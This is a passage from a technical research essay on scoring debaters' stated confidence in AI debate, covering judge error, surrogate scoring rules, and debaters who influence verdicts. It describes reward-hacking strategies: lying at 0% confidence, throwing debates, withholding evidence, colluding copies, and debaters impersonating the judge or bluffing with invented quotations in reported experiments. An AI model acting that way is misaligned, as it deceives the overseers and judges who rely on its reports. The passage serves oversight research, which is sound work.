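With the log score, a debater that gives an answer it knows is wrong and states 0% confidence scores 0, while an honest coin-flip answer scores about −0.19 on average. Tan and colleagues calculate that an honest answer averages above 0 only when its chance of being right is more than about 64.8%. A debater whose best answer has a 60% chance of being right would therefore score better by giving a knowingly false one at 0% confidence. Answers below the threshold are most common on the hardest questions, where Tan and colleagues saw accuracy fall most.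 Some of their models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

A likelier answer is always better for a debater if, at every level of stated confidence, the reward for being right is greater than the reward for being wrong. Suppose a debater's chance of being right rises slightly and its stated confidence, r, stays the same. Its expected reward changes in proportion to the difference between those two rewards. Adjusting r as well makes almost no difference, because a truthful report was already the best one. With the Brier loss and a bonus of 1 for being right, the difference is 2r, which is never negative. With the log score and the same bonus, it is 1 + ln(r/(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below about 27%.

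A trainer can fix this by limiting the range of reported confidence and giving the log score less weight. If reports must stay between 1/203 and 202/203, a right answer reported at the lowest permitted confidence gets a log score ln 202, or about 5.3, lower than a wrong one. Multiplying the log score by 1/5.3 makes that difference equal to the bonus for a correct answer, which is why Tan and colleagues' low-weight version did not reduce accuracy. Debates about nearly certain claims need a wider range. If reports can go from 0.01% to 99.99%, the largest difference is about 9.2, so the weight must be 0.11 or less.

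Tan and colleagues also tested a hybrid that gives a score of r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one. In theory it combines the advantages of both rules, because it is a proper scoring rule that penalises confident mistakes as severely as the log score does and always favours the likelier answer. But on the easiest part of one mathematics dataset, accuracy with the hybrid was 33.1%, compared with 53.1% for the correctness reward and 51.1% for the Brier version. On most other datasets, its accuracy was close to that of the correctness reward.

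The problem disappears when the debate is between two fixed answers and exactly one is right. If the likelier answer has probability q of being right, the other has probability 1 − q, and a truthful debater expects the same confidence score for either. The choice then depends only on the bonus for correctness, which makes the likelier answer's expected total 2q − 1 higher under both rules. If there is a third option that the debater knows is wrong, the log score can again give that option the highest expected total.

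### Why this score does not pay for good arguments

A debater whose stated confidence is scored against the true answer benefits from investigating the question and reading its opponent's arguments, which may contain something it missed, but it gains nothing by writing good arguments of its own.

Suppose a debater finds an error in its opponent's argument, and its confidence that its own side is right rises from 60% to 95%. Its expected Brier loss falls from 0.24 to 0.05. The debater gets this whole improvement by changing its stated confidence, whether or not it tells the judge about the error. If writing takes effort, or if the trainer penalises length, the debater does better by not mentioning the error.

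*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a cooperative form of debate. Five copies of a model answer a question, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds, and the majority answer is the final answer. There is no judge, and no copy is assigned a side. The researchers first trained the models to report their confidence, using a log-based reward scored against the true answers. Calibration error on hard questions fell from 0.26 to 0.17 for one model and from 0.22 to 0.15 for another, and accuracy rose by about one point for each.

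Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to use one another's confidence, rewarding both correct answers and accurate confidence. The models stopped discussing the others' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The training covered one turn at a time, so nothing a model wrote for the others could increase its own reward.

To fix this, the trainers added a bonus for phrases that suggest engagement, such as "I agree", "but I think" and "skeptical". The bonus had half the weight of the reward for a correct answer and more weight than the confidence score. A model could earn it by using the right phrases without making a useful criticism. The finished system improved on a simple majority vote. On difficult science questions that the models had not trained on, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 35.0% for one model and from 29.0% to 35.2% for the other. Calibrated confidence can therefore help models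 combine their answers, but the trainers had to reward discussion separately. In a debate with a judge, part of that reward could come from the verdict, but the judge's mistakes would then affect the reward again.

### From labelled questions to unlabelled ones

The questions for which debate is most needed usually have no labels. A trainer would have to score debaters on labelled questions and rely on them to report their confidence accurately on the rest.

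The evidence that calibration learned on one task carries over to others is encouraging but limited. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, training roughly halved calibration error on unfamiliar datasets. But the model trained on the reading task had an error of 0.21 on other tasks, seven times its error on the reading task itself. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on trivia, which greatly improved its calibration on medical questions but not on common-sense ones.

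Training the model itself transferred better than training a separate predictor of whether the model's answers were right. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' predictor was slightly better calibrated than their trained model on trivia, with a calibration error just under 0.02, but its error on the common-sense questions was 0.48.

These errors are large compared with the differences that can decide a debate. In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest and dishonest debaters' reports are less than 2 percentage points apart. Even the 0.03 error on the practised reading task is an average error of 3 percentage points. The error could be smaller for nearly certain claims, but a trainer would have to measure it on those claims before relying on such small differences.

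All of these tests used unfamiliar subjects, but the researchers could still check the answers, so the results provide little evidence about questions that nobody can check. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues tested debate itself on code and logic problems, and they do not assume that their results hold in areas where answers are harder to verify. Better scores on labelled questions also can't show whether a model reports its confidence honestly on every question or only on questions that look checkable, because both kinds of model would get the same reward in training.

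The choice of labelled questions also matters. Zhu and colleagues first trained on a random sample and got poor results. Their model was usually right and gave the highest confidence nearly every time, so the reward barely varied and the model had little to learn from. They got better results with harder questions, which the model answered correctly about half the time. As debaters improve, trainers will need harder questions to keep this balance, and reliable labels for those questions will be harder to get. Tan and colleagues warn that mistakes in marking answers can also bias the confidence a model learns to report.

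A trainer can check for overconfidence without labels when two answers can't both be right, because the probabilities a model gives them should add up to no more than 100%. In the *Beyond Binary Rewards* experiments, the model's totals were close to 100% on the reading task it was trained on and exceeded 100% on unfamiliar datasets, though by less than those of the model rewarded only for correctness. A trainer could run the same check on any unlabelled question by having two copies of a debater defend opposite answers. The check would catch copies that both report 80% confidence, but would miss a pair that reports 90% and 10% when the second answer is right.

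## Scoring against the judge's verdict when the judge errs

On questions without labels, a trainer can score a debater's stated confidence against the judge's verdict instead of the true answer. The debater then scores best by forecasting the verdict, and that forecast can differ greatly from its belief about which side is right. To see how much, suppose the arguments are over and the debater's report can't change the ruling. Real debaters also influence verdicts, which adds a separate problem.

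### From belief to forecast

Let q be the probability that a debater gives to its side being right, and let e be the judge's error rate, meaning the chance that the judge picks the wrong answer, whichever side that is. The judge can rule for the debater in two ways. Either the debater's side is right and the judge sees it, with probability q(1 − e), or its side is wrong and the judge errs, with probability (1 − q)e. Under a proper scoring rule, the best report is the total:

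q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e = e + (1 − 2e)q.

Suppose a debater is 95% sure of its side. If the judge errs 20% of the time, the debater's best report is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77. On a question the judge gets wrong 70% of the time, the best report is 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.32. The debater is equally sure of its side in both cases, but it reports low confidence in the second because it expects to lose. Reporting 95% there would raise its expected Brier loss from 0.22 to 0.61.

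| Belief that its side is right | Best report, judge errs 5% | Judge errs 20% | Judge errs 50% | Judge errs 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77% | 50% | 32% |
| 70% | 68% | 62% | 50% | 42% |
| 10% | 14% | 26% | 50% | 66% |

Judge error pushes every report towards 50%. At an error rate of 50%, the report carries no information about the debater's belief. Above that rate, the less the debater believes a side, the more confidence it reports in it.

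Judge errors pull a debater's best report toward 50%, which also weakens the reward for finding things out. When a debater's belief moves from 50% to 90% or 10%, its expected Brier loss against the true answer falls by 0.16. If the judge errs 20% of the time, the debater's best report moves only to 74% or 26%, and its expected loss against the verdict falls by 0.058. In general, an error rate of e multiplies the reduction in loss by (1 − 2e)².

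Judge error weakens the log score most on nearly certain claims, because it keeps every honest forecast away from certainty, where the log score is most useful. If the two debaters in Barnes and Christiano's 98% example convert their figures into forecasts of the verdict of a judge with a 1% error rate, they report about 97.0% and 99.0%, and the honest debater's expected lead under the log score falls from 0.086 nats to 0.013. At a 20% error rate, the lead is 0.0004 nats.

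### Mistakes that averaging cannot remove

Some judge errors are random. The same judge might rule differently on a second reading, so a trainer can collect several votes, as Kenton and colleagues did. If nine independent votes each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 2% of the time. But extra votes make a systematic error more likely. If the judge misunderstands the question and each vote has a 70% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 90% of the time.

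*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a research note from the UK AI Security Institute, draws the same distinction for human judges. A protocol can cope with random errors by repeating a question enough times, but it can avoid systematic errors only by asking different questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors in oversight. The institute's outline of a safety argument for debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), depends on this point. One of its key assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually end up judging.

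### Correcting for a known error rate

If the trainer knows how often the judge errs, it can undo the distortion. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a method for scoring forecasts against a noisy stand-in for the truth. It allows for two error rates. Let e₁ be the chance that the judge rules against a side that is right, and e₀ the chance that the judge rules for a side that is wrong. Let S(r, 1) be the ordinary score for a report r when the debater's side is right, and S(r, 0) the score when it is wrong. The surrogate score is

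- [(1 − e₀)S(r, 1) − e₁S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the judge rules for the debater;
- [(1 − e₁)S(r, 0) − e₀S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if the judge rules against it.

This score is unbiased. If the debater's side is right, the first line applies with probability 1 − e₁ and the second with probability e₁. In the average, the coefficients of S(r, 0) are −e₁(1 − e₁) and +e₁(1 − e₁), which cancel. The coefficients of S(r, 1) add up to (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₀ − e₁ and cancels the denominator. The expected score is therefore S(r, 1), the score the debater would have received from the true answer. The same steps give S(r, 0) when its side is wrong. Since the expected score matches the ordinary one in both cases, the debater again does best by reporting q.

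With both error rates at 20%, a report of 95% gets a corrected Brier loss of −0.2975 if the judge rules for the debater and 1.2025 if the judge rules against it. When the debater's side is right, the average is 0.8 × (−0.2975) + 0.2 × 1.2025 = 0.0025, which is the ordinary Brier loss for reporting 95% on a true claim. For a debater with a 95% chance of being right, reporting 95% now has an expected loss of 0.0475, compared with 0.080 for reporting 77%, which was the best report under the uncorrected score.

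A trainer can also work backwards from the forecast. If the debater reports a 77% chance of winning, its belief must be (0.77 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.95. Wang and Yu describe a version of this called forward correction. The debater reports its belief r, the trainer converts it to a forecast of winning, here 0.2 + 0.6r, and an ordinary scoring rule compares that forecast with the verdict. For the Brier score with equal error rates, forward correction and the surrogate score differ only by a constant and a scale factor. For the log score, forward correction is much safer because the converted forecast always lies between 20% and 80%. Under the surrogate log score, a debater who reports 99.99% scores about 3.1 if it wins and about −12.3 if it loses.

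Both corrections leave a noisier training signal. Liu and Chen show that the variance grows as the sum of the error rates, e₀ + e₁, approaches 1. For the debater who is 95% sure, a 20% error rate makes the variance of the surrogate Brier score about 10 times as large as with true answers, so a trainer would need about 10 times as many debates for the same precision. At a 40% error rate, the factor is about 127. When the two rates sum to 1, the verdict is unrelated to the truth and no correction exists.

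Forecasting research gives some support for scoring against a stand-in for the truth. Liu and Chen used other people's answers, and on seven sets of human judgments their scores ranked people much as scores based on the truth did. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews work on a related method of applying an ordinary scoring rule to a proxy outcome. In one experiment on unlikely events, this method improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did. In another, people forecast box office takings and earned more for being close to the median forecast. They did better than chance, but they were much more accurate on other questions where the experimenters compared their estimates with the real figures. This comparison is only suggestive, because the questions differed and it isn't clear how well the participants understood the reward for being close to the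 median.

### When the error rate is wrong

If the trainer assumes an error rate of a and the debater expects to win with probability p, the best report under the surrogate Brier score is (p − a)/(1 − 2a), limited to the range 0 to 100%. This report equals the debater's belief only if a is the true error rate. The table gives the best report for a debater who is 95% sure when the trainer assumes a 20% error rate.

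| Judge's actual error rate | Chance of winning | Best report under the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 100% |
| 20% | 77% | 95% |
| 30% | 68% | 80% |
| 70% | 32% | 20% |

On the question the judge usually gets wrong, the correction moves the report from 32% to 20%, further from the debater's belief. Overestimating the error rate causes a different problem under the log score. When the judge errs 10% of the time and the trainer assumes 20%, the debater's expected surrogate score rises without limit as its report approaches 100%.

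Correcting for the judge's average error rate works only while the debater knows no more than the trainer about where the judge goes wrong. Suppose a judge errs on 10% of debates about easy questions and 60% of debates about hard ones, and four questions in five are easy. The average error rate is 20%, and a trainer who measures it perfectly will correct for 20%. A debater that is 95% confident in its answer every time will report 95%, as intended, if it can't tell which questions the judge finds hard. If it can tell, it will report 100% on the easy questions and 35% on the hard ones. Training against verdicts rewards the debater for learning to tell them apart.

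Trainers might try to estimate the error rates without labels. Liu and Chen compare answers from three people on each of many questions, counting how often one person answers yes, how often two do, and how often all three do. These frequencies determine both rates, provided the trainer knows whether yes or no is the correct answer to more of the questions. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) notes that, under certain assumptions, the estimates approach the true rates as the numbers of forecasters and events grow. *Replication Markets* (2020), a project that asked forecasters whether published findings would hold up, used the technique because few of the studies would ever be repeated. It describes the remaining challenge as finding a stand-in for the true outcome with known error rates.

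The method assumes that the sources of the comparison answers err independently, conditional on the true answer, but three copies of a judge reading the same misleading transcript don't. If they always err together, they always agree, and the method estimates their error rate as zero. Using a different model as a critic may not help if it is closely related to the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* raises the possibility that models from the same family miss the same errors, and its researchers thought this likely enough to plan a test. The method also fails when the two answers are right equally often, as happens when a trainer shuffles their order. Liu and Chen suggest adding or removing some questions with known labels so that one answer is right more often.

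### How judges err against trained debaters

The judge's error rate measured before training is an average over arguments that a trained debater may never use. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related point that optimisation in AI-written research concentrates mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Kenton and colleagues saw this happen when they trained their solver, Alice, without her critic, Bob. Alice began to insert comments that impersonated Bob or the judge. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, fell steadily. When right and wrong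 solutions are equally common and the judge errs equally often on both, this correlation equals 1 − 2e, the same factor that narrows the range of a debater's forecasts.

The exploitation developed faster with smaller training sets. Kenton and colleagues infer that skill at fooling a judge carries over to new questions more easily than skill at mathematics, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are similar on every question.

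The critic can also cause the judge to err. Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by another team, in which a proposer solved mathematics problems, a critic attacked the solutions and a weaker judge accepted or rejected them. The proposer and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, limited to 768 tokens per turn, and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The proposer became more accurate on unseen problems, and did better than one trained without a critic but worse than one trained on true answers. But in the version where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 training steps of 512 debates each, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic in that version had learned to attack every solution in harsh language. It had also learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct and then attack it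 in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The verdicts of a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, worsened in the same way but more slowly. These results come from a single random seed, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

Solutions can be better even when the judge is worse, because rejecting right solutions and accepting wrong ones have different effects. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of right solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The proposer wins 30% of the time when it is right and 10% when it is wrong, so it still gains by being right. But its forecast of the verdict would be a poor guide to whether the solution is right. A proposer that is 95% sure of its solution would report 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 29%. A trainer who knew both rates could recover the proposer's confidence as (0.29 − 0.1)/0.2 = 0.95, but one who assumed equal error rates could not.

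The judge's errors also vary by subject. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitates training by sampling many answers and keeping the one the judge likes best. The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debaters and a weaker judge, on 28 questions. On programming problems, raising the number of sampled answers from one to 20 increased the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, the same change raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and on formal mathematical proofs. Letting the proposer rebut the critic then helped on programming and puzzles but lowered accuracy on proofs. The judge's error rate therefore depends on both the subject and the debate protocol, so a rate that a trainer measured for one protocol would be wrong for another.

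Kenton and colleagues found a similar benefit from extra turns when they weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed often, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and he easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal from Alice slowed the judge's decline and brought Alice's accuracy close to what she reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge.

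### The same errors under a win reward

A win reward also depends on the verdict, so the judge's mistakes affect it too. The debater who is 95% sure wins 77% of the time with the judge who errs 20% of the time, and 32% of the time on the question that the judge usually gets wrong. It would report the same numbers as forecasts. Both rewards favor the answer that the judge is more likely to choose, whether or not that answer is correct.

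Rewarding wins and rewarding accurate forecasts give a debater different incentives when it can choose its side. On the question with a 70% error rate, a debater rewarded for winning raises its expected reward from 0.32 to 0.68 by switching to the answer it believes is wrong. A debater rewarded only for its forecast gains nothing by switching, because it can report 32% for one answer or 68% for the other, and its expected Brier loss is 0.22 either way. Scoring only the forecast therefore removes the incentive to abandon a true answer that the judge is likely to reject, but also the incentive to choose a true answer that the judge is likely to accept. Adding a bonus for winning restores both incentives. On this question, a bonus of 1 would raise the expected reward for switching by 0.36.

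Random judge error weakens the incentive from the forecast score more than the incentive from a win reward. With a 20% error rate, the advantage of defending the likelier answer under a win reward shrinks to 60% of its value with a perfect judge, while the gain from acquiring information under the Brier score shrinks to 36%. Multiplying the Brier score by a constant would restore the average incentive but also amplify the noise.

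Unlike a debater rewarded for winning, a debater trained to forecast verdicts reports a number after every debate that an overseer might mistake for the probability that an answer is true. If the judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the debater can honestly report near certainty that the judge will accept such an answer, and a user who read this as confidence in the answer itself would be badly misled.

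### A low forecast as a warning

An honest forecast might still be useful for oversight, because a debater who defends a side while forecasting defeat could be signalling that the judge is about to make a mistake. But the forecast alone doesn't distinguish that case from an ordinary weak argument. A debater forecasts a 32% chance of winning if it is 95% sure its side is correct and expects the judge to err 70% of the time, but also if it is only 20% sure and expects the judge to err 20% of the time.

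An overseer would need the debater to report both the chance that its side is right (q) and the chance that the judge will rule for it (p). If the judge errs equally often in both directions, the debater's implied estimate of the error rate is (q − p)/(2q − 1). For example, q = 95% and p = 32% give 0.63/0.9 = 70%, while q = 20% and p = 32% give 20%. Under the same assumption, q and p fall on opposite sides of 50% exactly when the debater thinks the judge is more likely to be wrong than right. An overseer could send those debates to a more careful judge. The formula gives no estimate when q is 50%, and it is unreliable close to that point.

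The two reports need different scores. If the trainer scored both against the verdict, the debater would forecast the verdict twice, and if the trainer left the first unscored, the debater would have no incentive to report honestly. The first report needs to be checked against something more reliable than the judge, such as labels or a slow investigation by a team of experts. If the trainer investigates a random 2% of debates and applies a proper scoring rule to those, honest reporting still earns the best expected score, provided that the debater can't predict which debates will be picked or influence what the experts conclude. For tasks without clear answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest measuring performance with a stronger model that takes no part in training, and that model could also score the first report. But if it made the same mistakes as the judge, the two reports would agree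 and give no warning.

Some evidence suggests that a debater could have the knowledge that the first report requires. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and used true answers to train Bob in two ways. When they rewarded him for classifying her solutions as right or wrong, he learned to do it reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. Knowing the truth and getting the judge to accept it were separate skills, and the difference between the two reports is meant to show that gap. They didn't ask Bob for either probability, so we don't know whether he could have predicted which correct verdicts the judge would reject.

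Debaters could also raise false alarms to get an unfavourable verdict reviewed. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a limit on how often a debater can reject the judge's answers. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob fixes a rule in advance that picks out questions on which he doesn't trust the judge. The rule may cover only a small fraction ε of all questions, and Bob may replace the judge's answers to those questions with his own. With ideal players, Alice can then win only if she has an argument that still holds under any set of judge errors of that size.

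The protocol depends on which questions count towards the fraction. A judge may err on 1% of the questions that people normally ask, but trained debaters might steer most of their debates into that 1%. A trainer can read the debaters' questions from the transcripts, but must still assume an error rate for them. A commenter on the proposal added that the answers relevant to any one dispute may be a tiny share of all questions, so Bob could reject every one of them and defeat a sound argument. Another asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers. One reply was that larger, more expert teams could check some of them. The other was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly, which sets the limit by what the protocol can tolerate rather than by how often the judge is wrong.

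## Debaters who can influence the verdict they are scored on

A debater that forecasts the verdict also helps to produce it, and the usual guarantee that proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts doesn't cover this case. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person paying the forecaster can influence the predicted event. Without that assumption, a proper scoring rule affects what a debater argues as well as the confidence it reports.

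### The reward for a predictable verdict

Let w be the chance that the judge rules for the debater's side once the arguments are over. Suppose the trainer scores the debater alone, using the Brier score to compare its reported chance of winning with the verdict, and the judge never sees the report. The report then can't affect the verdict, so the debater does best by reporting w truthfully. Its expected loss is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 and 0.09 when w is either 0.1 or 0.9.

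The debater reports its confidence honestly, but it can still reduce its expected loss by arguing in a way that moves w, its chance of winning, further from 50% in either direction. Take a debater that would win 60% of the time if it argued as well as it could and 10% of the time if it argued badly. Its expected loss is 0.24 if it argues well and 0.09 if it argues badly, so it does best to argue badly and truthfully report a 10% chance of winning.

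Losing on purpose is also easier than winning, because an opponent resists every attempt to win, while a debater can always concede or contradict itself. If it concedes and reports a 0% chance of winning, its scoring loss is close to zero on any question. This does no harm when the debater's side is wrong, but when its side is right and hard to explain, the judge gets the wrong answer and the debater still gets an almost perfect score. None of the debate experiments described so far rewarded debaters in this way, so the incentive to lose on purpose is inferred from the scoring rule, not observed in experiments.

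The same preference for certainty appears in other kinds of forecasting. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. In the example, readers react to the prediction, so that publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make that the actual probability of a run. All three forecasts are therefore honest, but the AI's expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. This gives the AI a reason to avoid 60% but no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

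Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives an example with the log score. A decision maker wants a good outcome and can choose between two actions, one that produces it 50% of the time and one that produces it 25% of the time. A truthful forecast has an expected log score of −0.69 for the better action and −0.56 for the worse one. The forecaster therefore gets a better expected score by making the better action look bad, so that the decision maker picks the worse one, whose outcome is more predictable.

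Adding a second debater doesn't solve the problem if the trainer scores each one separately. When one side has a chance w of winning, the other has 1 − w, and both have the same expected loss, w(1 − w). Both debaters therefore have an incentive to make the debate one-sided, and a concession by either lowers the expected loss for both.

The incentive is weaker when each participant has little influence. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose a prediction market that settles questions using evidence submitted by its own traders. They distinguish a trader's belief about the question from its belief about how the market will settle, which depends partly on the evidence the trader chooses to submit. They prove that traders do nearly as well as possible by submitting all their evidence and reporting truthfully, provided that holding evidence back would barely change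 how the market settles. That condition is plausible with hundreds of pieces of evidence from many traders. In a debate, two debaters supply all the arguments, so the proof gives little reassurance.

### How much winning has to count

A trainer can discourage throwing by also paying the debater for winning. Suppose the reward has weight 1 − L on winning, which is worth 1, and weight L on the Brier score. A debater that reports truthfully expects

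(1 − L)w − Lw(1 − w) = (1 − 2L)w + Lw².

The slope of this expression is 1 − 2L + 2Lw, which is the marginal value of a higher chance of winning. If L is at most one half, the slope is never negative, so a debater never gains by throwing the debate. If L is 0.75, the slope is −0.5 + 1.5w, which is negative when w is below one third. A debater with a 30% chance of winning would then gain by making its case slightly worse.

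The slope only describes small changes. Because the expected reward curves upwards, a debater may gain by giving up completely even when a small reduction in w would lower its reward. Giving up and reporting 0% earns 0. With L = 0.75, the expected reward from continuing is w(0.75w − 0.5), which is negative when w is between 0 and two thirds. At w = 0.5 it is −0.0625, so a debater with an even chance of winning would gain by conceding, even though it would lose by arguing slightly worse.

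| Weight on the Brier score (L) | A slightly worse case pays if w is below | Giving up completely pays if w is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | never | never |
| 0.6 | 17% | 33% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

The algebra is the same as for a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer at 0% confidence, with the chance of winning in place of the chance of being right. Assigning sides prevents that strategy, but a debater can still throw the debate by arguing badly for whichever side it is given.

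A weight of one half gives a weak debater little reason to try. Raising its chance of winning from 5% to 15% adds 0.01 to its expected reward, while a rise from 85% to 95% adds 0.09. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) addresses a related problem in training single models to use tools. With equal weights on correctness and the Brier score, a correct answer given at 0% confidence earns the same as a wrong one given at 0%. The researchers cut the Brier weight to a third of the weight on correctness, which corresponds to L = 0.25. At that setting, the debater's same two improvements would add 0.055 and 0.095.

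If an unclipped log score has any weight, rewarding winning can't entirely remove the incentive to give up. *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that a large enough bonus for correctness always removes it if the gap between the penalties for right and wrong answers is bounded, but the log score's gap grows without limit as confidence approaches zero. Still, with nine tenths of the weight on winning and one tenth on the log score, a debater gains by giving up only if its chance of winning is below about 0.03%.

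The requirement that winning should always be rewarded has a precedent in research on forecasters who can influence the outcomes they predict. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) worried that a company's internal market on whether a product will launch could reward employees for sabotaging the launch. In their model, experts care only about their payment, and after reporting a forecast they can change the probabilities of the outcomes. Shi and colleagues characterise every proper scoring rule that never rewards an action harmful to the principal, the person who pays for the forecasts.

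Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, apply this idea to a worker who helps predict when a task will be finished and who can work slowly but not faster than their best. They show that a proper scoring rule keeps the worker at full effort only if, whatever the prediction, finishing later never raises the worker's score. A debater's version of this condition is that, whatever it has reported, winning must pay at least as much as losing. If it reported r, the difference is

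[(1 − L) − L(1 − r)²] − [−Lr²] = 1 − 2L + 2Lr,

which is smallest at r = 0. The condition therefore gives the same limit, L ≤ ½.

The comparison fails because an employer wants the task finished early, while a trainer wants the judge to reach the true answer, whichever debater it favors. Rewarding each debater for winning keeps it from losing on purpose, but also rewards the debater on the wrong side for misleading the judge. The trainer has to rely on the other debater to prevent the judge from being misled.

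Shi and colleagues also prove that, with n experts, the principal may in the worst case have to multiply the usual payment by a factor proportional to n to protect against harmful actions. This matters less in training, where rewards are numbers rather than money. The drawback for a debate trainer is that at least half the reward's weight must go to winning, which leaves less for accurate reports.

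The win bonus also fails to stop two debaters from cooperating. Bacon and colleagues require that a worker and a manager can't raise their combined score by agreeing to slow the work down. Two opposing debaters can't meet the equivalent condition under this reward. Exactly one of them wins, so their win bonuses always add up to 1 − L, and their combined expected reward is

1 − L − 2Lw(1 − w).

With L = ½, this is 0.25 for an even debate and 0.5 for one that a debater has agreed to lose. The loser would do better by breaking the agreement, but copies of one model might still learn to take turns losing. Scoring each debater relative to its opponent removes the joint gain, but Hudson's proof for that remedy assumes that forecasters influence events only through their forecasts, and debaters also act every time they argue. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, under *safe predictive agents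 with joint scoring rules*, one participant agreed that forecasters who could also act could make their own forecasts more accurate.

### Reports before and after the arguments

Whether a debater reports before or after arguing matters only when it learns something during the debate. If it knows in advance how the debate will go, it can choose the most predictable result it can bring about and report that result at either point.

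Suppose it reports r before the arguments. Its expected Brier loss is then

r² + (1 − 2r)w,

a straight line in w. After a report below 50%, every increase in the chance of winning raises the loss. Take a debater that reports a 30% chance of winning and then finds an argument that would raise it to 90%. If it keeps the argument to itself, its expected loss is 0.21. If it uses the argument, the loss is 0.45. Had the trainer asked for the report at the end, the debater could have used the argument, reported 90% and expected a loss of only 0.09.

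A debater that must report its confidence before the arguments can therefore have a reason to suppress its best evidence. The same limit on L prevents this. With equal weights on winning and the Brier score, using the argument raises the win part of the expected reward by 0.30 and lowers the Brier part by 0.12, for a net gain of 0.18.

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, show that early reports can be accurate and still distort behaviour. In their model, a worker predicts whether she will take a photograph tomorrow during the day or at night, then learns the weather and decides. She knows the chances of each kind of weather, and her payment depends on both her prediction and her choice. Oka and colleagues prove that her best prediction always matches how she will behave if the payment is a strictly proper scoring rule, and that the match can fail under any other payment.

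The worker's behaviour can still change to suit the prediction. In their example, she prefers daytime work in sun (70% likely) and night work in rain (10%), and has no preference under cloud (20%). With a maximum score of 5, her best option is to work in the daytime unless it rains, and to predict daytime work with 90% probability. If the maximum score were 10, she would do better to work in the daytime even in rain and predict it with certainty. On average, she would lose 0.8 in value from the work itself but gain about 0.94 in her score. A debater that gives too much weight to its forecast relative to winning would make the same kind of trade.

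A report made after the last speech but before the verdict avoids this commitment, and the debater can base it on the whole debate. The debater still has an incentive to throw the debate, because it knows while arguing that a report will follow. Without training, a later report also isn't necessarily more accurate. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were untrained, and their average bet moved further from the correct average of 50% with each speech.

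### Reports that the judge can see

If the judge reads a debater's stated confidence before deciding, that number can influence the verdict. Oesterheld and colleagues study this as performative prediction, in which a prediction affects the outcome it predicts. They describe the effect with a function f, where f(r) is the debater's chance of winning after reporting r. An honest report is a fixed point, where f(r) = r, so the number is still accurate after the judge has read it. They assume that the forecaster, here the debater, knows f and chooses the report with the best expected score.

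The debater's expected Brier loss is r² + (1 − 2r)f(r). Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives

r − f(r) = f′(r)(r − ½),

where f′(r) is the change in the chance of winning per unit change in the report. The left side is the error in the report. It is zero only if the judge ignores small changes in the report or the report is 50%. Otherwise, when a higher report helps the debater, its best report is too extreme.

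Suppose each 10-point increase in stated confidence raises the chance of winning by 2 points, a slope of 0.2. If a report of 80% would be honest, the debater does best to report 90%. This raises its chance of winning to 82% and lowers its expected loss from 0.16 to 0.154. If a report of 20% would be honest, it does best to report 10%, which lowers its chance of winning to 18%. With a slope of 0.5 or more, the best report in a linear example like this is 100% or 0%.

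Adding a win bonus changes the direction of the error for weak sides and increases it for strong ones:

| Honest report | Best report, Brier score only | Resulting chance of winning | Best report, equal weight on winning | Resulting chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 27% | 21% |
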